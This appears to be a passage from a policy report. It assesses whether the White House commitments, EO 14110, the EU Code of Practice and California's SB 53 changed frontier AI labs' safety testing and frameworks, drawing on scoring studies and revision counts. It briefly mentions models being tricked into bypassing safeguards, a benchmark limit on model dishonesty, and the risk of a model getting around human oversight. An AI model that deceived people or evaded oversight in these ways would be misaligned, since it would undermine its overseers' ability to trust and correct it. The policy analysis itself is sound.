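Wang and colleagues scored the conduct of 16 companies on the White House commitments of 2023. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether the company tested its models itself, whether outsiders tested them, and whether the tests covered the risks listed in the commitment. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence and a 0 if they didn't.

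OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), each scored at least 60%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, where companies averaged 17% and 11 of them, including Meta, scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company did the work, but it may still have done it. Companies have good reason to keep their security secret, and they promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. Some also build few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

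A high score does not show that the commitments caused the conduct either. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't measure change. OpenAI was already red-teaming its models by then. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, for example six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the companies would have taken those actions anyway.

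Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the promises in each company's safety framework. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | xAI | Median of all 12 companies | Best score on every criterion, combined |
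|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 16% | 18% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 13% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 28% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 25% | 16% | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors. A law could therefore raise standards substantially without requiring anything untried.

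The scores are weak evidence of practice, because a lab may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The ranking also depends on the measure. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, but a rating by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. OpenAI scored 83% in one study and 33% in SaferAI's, and both results can be right because SaferAI set a far higher standard.

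Scores become more useful when researchers repeat the grading with the same method. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates both SB 53 and the EU's safety duties, so its results could be a baseline for a study of the 2026 frameworks.

### What happened when a rule disappeared

Under Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training run, how it protected the weights, and its red-teaming results. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make this mandatory, which Republicans and the industry saw as overreach, according to Axios. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

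There is no public sign that labs tested their models less after the order was revoked, as one would expect if it had been their main reason for testing. Within about four months, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for o3 and Claude Opus 4 that described work by outside testers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

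The evidence on disclosure is more mixed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that developers became less transparent after an initial improvement, but the index covers much more than safety tests. Grok 4 seems more relevant, because it is one of the few models thought to exceed 10^26 operations, so the order would have required xAI to report its red-teaming results. But xAI would have sent that report to the government, so the lack of a public model card doesn't show what officials would have received.

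In 2023, OpenAI promised in its written policy to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its releases. In the April 2025 version, published three months after the order ended, Zhu found only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes omitted this one. Yet OpenAI kept giving the government access, and CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that July. Anyone who read only the documents would have wrongly concluded that the practice had changed too.

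The end of the order is a weak test of whether it changed what labs did. Its duty covered few models, and the labs' testing agreements and White House commitments remained in place after it ended. The EU's Code was only months away, so a lab that stopped testing would soon have had to start again. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that the order added little testing at labs that already did a lot of it.

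The end of the reporting requirement may have affected the government more than it changed the labs' practices. Axios points out that companies had been required to report whether people could trick their models into bypassing safeguards. That kind of weakness led to the export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. With a year or two of such reports, officials might have had a better idea of how serious the Fable finding was.

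### Comparing signatories with the rest

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole EU Code of Practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. In principle, researchers could estimate the effect of signing with a simple subtraction:

effect of signing = change among signatories − change among non-signatories

One can estimate a rule's effect by measuring how much a group subject to the rule changed and subtracting how much a group not subject to it changed. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better models or public alarm. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

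xAI can't serve as a non-signatory here, because the chapter it signed is the one that contains the safety duties. That leaves one company, Meta, which the AI Act and SB 53 bind anyway. Even a perfect comparison would therefore measure the effect of signing the Code, rather than the effect of regulation.

The best data come from Zhu, who matched each commitment in one version of a lab's framework to its counterpart in the next and recorded whether it had become stronger or weaker. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No second person coded the changes independently, and Anthropic's AI helped assess Anthropic and its rivals. The counts below cover the revisions in Zhu's main analysis that labs published after the EU's duties began in August 2025. OpenAI did not revise its Preparedness Framework in that time.

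| Company | Revisions | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 and 2026 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | August and December 2025, June 2026 | 42 | 23 | 22 |
| Meta | 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Excluding additions, the three full signatories weakened, removed or moved commitments in 78% of their changes, compared with 65% for xAI and 46% for Meta. Taken literally, these figures would mean that signing the Code makes a lab's promises worse.

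A better explanation is that the figure mostly reflects Anthropic, which made more than half of the signatories' changes. Anthropic also had the most detailed promises to remove, and it moved some of them into a separate document for regulators. Without Anthropic, the signatories' share falls to about 60%, close to xAI's.

We also can't calculate the change for Meta, because it had published no full revision before August 2025. It had replaced its first framework in March 2025, though, without changing the version number. One edit narrowed the framework's scope to models that exceed the frontier, leaving out those that only match it. Meta's 57 additions in 2026 came after California's SB 53 began to require a published framework, so that law is at least as likely a cause as any EU rule.

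xAI's record is more useful as a test of what signing prevents. On 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the EU's duties began, xAI published a revised framework. Stelling and colleagues found that it had dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Where xAI had previously committed to notifying law enforcement immediately, it now said that it "may notify" them. The company also removed capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft, a month after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

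In June 2026, xAI removed another number. It had promised to deploy only systems that were dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark, a lenient limit. According to Zhu, the company replaced this with general language about "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and a "margin of security". The public text became less precise, though the Code probably influenced it, since the new wording resembles the Code's. The AI Office may have a fuller version, because labs can publish just a summary of the framework they send it.

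### Documents written for the law

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Since December 2025 it has kept both the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53 and other legal duties.

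Zhu reproduces the compliance framework's list of changes, which shows influence in both directions. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the framework's threshold for automated AI research to match a change in its voluntary policy, so in that case the lab's own thinking shaped the legal document.

In March 2026 Anthropic added early risk tiers for harmful manipulation to its compliance framework. Its voluntary policy has no such threshold, according to the company's summary of its commitments. The EU Code covers manipulation and SB 53 doesn't, so the Code is very probably the reason for the new tiers. Anthropic has not said whether the tiers led its engineers to run new tests.

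OpenAI brought manipulation back in the same way. It dropped persuasion from the main categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then included manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026 to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code may have led OpenAI to put manipulation back in its documents without leading it to add a new test before launch.

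The framework also follows the law closely in other places. It covers some internal use of models, but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, which is the internal risk that SB 53 singles out. OpenAI also uses its tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", which partly answers the Midas Project's complaint that the company published no tiers for its recent models.

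OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If so, the newer document should have changed little about how OpenAI tests for weapons or hacking.

### What labs weakened, and why

Zhu examined twelve revisions by seven companies and found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Zhu counted small and large changes equally, and counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening. Without those mixed cases, the share is still 70%.

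| Lab and date | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | How the lab accounted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No allowance for rivals' conduct | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly risky model without comparable ones | Listed the change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI research gives doubled progress as an example | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
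| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if the required protections are not ready | Delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a clear lead | Explained at length |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | At least every twelve months | Cited "regulatory obligations" |
| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Listed the change |

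Microsoft's revision is the most direct evidence here that a rule caused a lab to change a commitment, in this case by loosening it. The EU Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year, and Microsoft relaxed its own schedule to match. The commitment is small, and Microsoft may still hold the discussions more often. But the case illustrates how a legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a stricter commitment.

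Anthropic's revision matters most, because the pause was the strongest promise in its original policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer pauses while others continue. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It thinks the best way to carry out those recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee every frontier developer, possibly through national regulation.

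If we take that reasoning at face value, Anthropic weakened its promise partly because no rule held its competitors to the same promise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made allowances for competitors' behaviour in their 2025 revisions. The labs' stated reasons for weakening their frameworks therefore have more to do with competition than with any law, although competition is also a convenient reason to give.

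Anthropic added new duties at the same time. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In April it gave the power to approve outside reviewers of the Risk Reports to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board.

When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". It dropped the pause openly two months later, with an account of the changes that ran to more than 14,000 words, but Zhu judged that the account clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. It did not mention, for example, that Anthropic had ended its rule to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a promise that an auditor could easily have checked. SB 53 may not have required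 any explanation, because Anthropic treats the compliance framework, not this policy, as its framework under the law.

Other labs' accounts of their revisions were no clearer. Zhu looked at eight revisions for which the company had published some account and found that readers could not identify 64% of the material changes from it. For about half of those changes, the account named the general subject but not what had changed. Readers could not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The overall share was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. There is no sign that the law made the accounts clearer, though eight revisions are too few to show that it made them less clear.

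SB 53 requires a lab to justify a material change but lets it do so in general terms. Zhu proposes also requiring labs to list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy would provide most of this information and takes almost no effort to produce. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

### Who is responsible inside the lab?

Signatories to the EU Code must also decide who inside the company answers for serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that they must assign:

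- oversight, normally by the board
- ownership, meaning the managers who handle the risks
- support and monitoring, by people who advise those managers and check on them
- assurance, such as internal or external audits.

The people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could affect engineering directly, since a risk officer with a computing budget can run a test that a product team would rather skip.

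Most frameworks had little of this in 2025. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the 12 companies a score of zero on whether they had an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored well. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI did score well for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the company's leaders.

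OpenAI's 2026 framework names legal entities rather than officers. An American company is responsible for complying with California's law, and an Irish subsidiary is responsible for the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework doesn't say who holds the other three responsibilities, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail. OpenAI had no obvious reason to set up the Irish arrangement except EU law, but the engineer who runs a biology test may not have noticed any difference.

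The Commission published its report in October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, and said that the four responsibilities most needed clarification. Labs that had assigned them only loosely may therefore have been unsure what the Code required.

The people in these jobs could say what the rules changed, but the three studies above relied on documents instead of interviewing them. Researchers could use a short survey to ask engineers which tests they started because of a law, which they would drop if the law were repealed, and whether a legal duty had ever given them more time before a launch. The answers could be self-serving, but they would address the question directly.

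### Four views of what the rules do

One view is that the rules mostly codify what labs already did. This fits the evidence well for weapons and cyber testing at Anthropic and OpenAI. It also helps explain why OpenAI could propose, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a national framework based on the consensus in state laws. The view fits less well for manipulation and risk roles, where the EU Code included measures that some labs lacked. American states also codified the labs' frameworks and reports but not Anthropic's promise to pause, which Anthropic later dropped.

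Others see the rules as a minimum standard for labs that had done the least. If so, the weakest frameworks should improve most. Meta's 57 additions fit this prediction. So do the changes xAI published on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, which added five commitments, strengthened three and weakened one. But six months later xAI weakened or removed 24 commitments and strengthened only ten. Zhu found no published account of that revision, although SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a justification for material changes. If the changes were material in the law's sense, xAI seems to have ignored the rules without any public penalty.

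A minimum standard also can't improve practice at labs it doesn't cover. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that matches real cases to legal rules, uses Mistral's model card for Mixtral 8x7B as an example of the thin reporting that California's legislators wanted to end. The card gave benchmark scores but few details of safety testing. But Epoch AI estimates that no Mistral model exceeds SB 53's compute threshold.

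The sceptical view is that the rules mainly produce paperwork. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate documents for regulators, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to its version. By November 2025, METR's template framework (2025) marked which passages came from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

The documents clearly multiplied, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests stayed the same, because the best evidence is in confidential reports. The documents also have some practical effect, since the Midas Project based its complaints on them.

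The last view, that rules change decisions only when a release is at stake, is overstated. The strongest cases of cause and effect do involve releases. Anthropic trained a new classifier after the government forced Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request. But OpenAI also fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day although nobody had threatened to block the product, and the Code seems to have led two labs to add manipulation to the risks their frameworks cover.

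These release cases may also look stronger because they are easier to see. With one order, one company and only a few days involved, there are few other explanations for the change. If the EU Code led a lab to hire two more biologists in 2025, their work might have changed more tests than the Fable order did, but an outsider would have almost no way to trace those changes to the Code.
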